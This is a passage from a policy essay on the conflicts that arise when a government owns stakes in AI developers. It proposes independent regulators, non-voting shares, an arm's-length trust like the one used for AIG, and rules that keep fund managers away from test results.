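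The two-stage scheme works because the regulator uses its own estimate of the danger and counts harm to everyone. A regulator that shares an owner with the developer may do neither. If a minister persuaded the regulator to accept the developer's $50 estimate in the example, the regulator would allow a trial with 100,000 people. The net benefit would fall from $2.5 million to nothing, and the regulator might then approve a harmful model based on the same optimistic estimate.

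Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that everyone sees the results of the trial. The AEC's cooling tests show that this assumption can easily fail when the same agency promotes a technology and judges its safety. When a government both owns and regulates a laboratory, a ministry can order the laboratory to hand over everything, but the government can also keep the results to itself.

The scheme could still work for a state-owned developer if the regulator had its own experts, answered to a different minister and had to publish the trial results before deciding. The government could also keep the model off the market by default unless the regulator approves it in writing. A minister who wanted an early release would then need a named official to sign a statement that the published evidence might contradict.

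### Shares without a say over releases

The United States is more likely to buy minority stakes in AI developers than to take them over. CBS News reports that Democrats in Congress worry that nothing stops such stakes from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions. The administration made its recent investments without the congressional approval that the 2008 bank rescues had, so Congress had no chance to attach conditions.

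The simplest condition would be for the government to hold only non-voting shares. It would receive dividends and any rise in value, but couldn't vote for directors who promised faster releases or for more careful ones, so any testing duties would have to come from a law or contract. The government also shouldn't have special rights over the company, unless they concern safety alone. The R Street Institute notes that the administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials with a general veto over an AI developer could just as easily use it for reasons unrelated to safety.

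Non-voting shares wouldn't stop a president from calling the chief executive, as the White House's intervention at Nvidia suggests. An arm's-length fund could put some distance between the president and the company. After the 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed the government's stake of almost 80% in a trust with three independent trustees, because owning the shares directly could have conflicted with its work as a bank supervisor. A similar trust for AI shares would keep them out of the Commerce Department, where CAISI does its testing. The trustees might need to be private citizens with a narrow legal duty, since after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss government officials who did the same job.

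The fund could also publish a rule barring its managers from discussing release dates, testing budgets or test results with the developer or the institute, and keep a public record of every meeting. A journalist who found an unrecorded meeting would then have evidence of a broken rule, whereas today the same meeting might look like ordinary business.

The ban should cover information in both directions. If CAISI found a serious fault in an unreleased model, a fund that knew about it could sell its shares before the price fell. That would invite the kind of insider trading charge that Trump worried about with Nvidia. Fund managers would be much less exposed to such a charge if they learned test results only when the public did.
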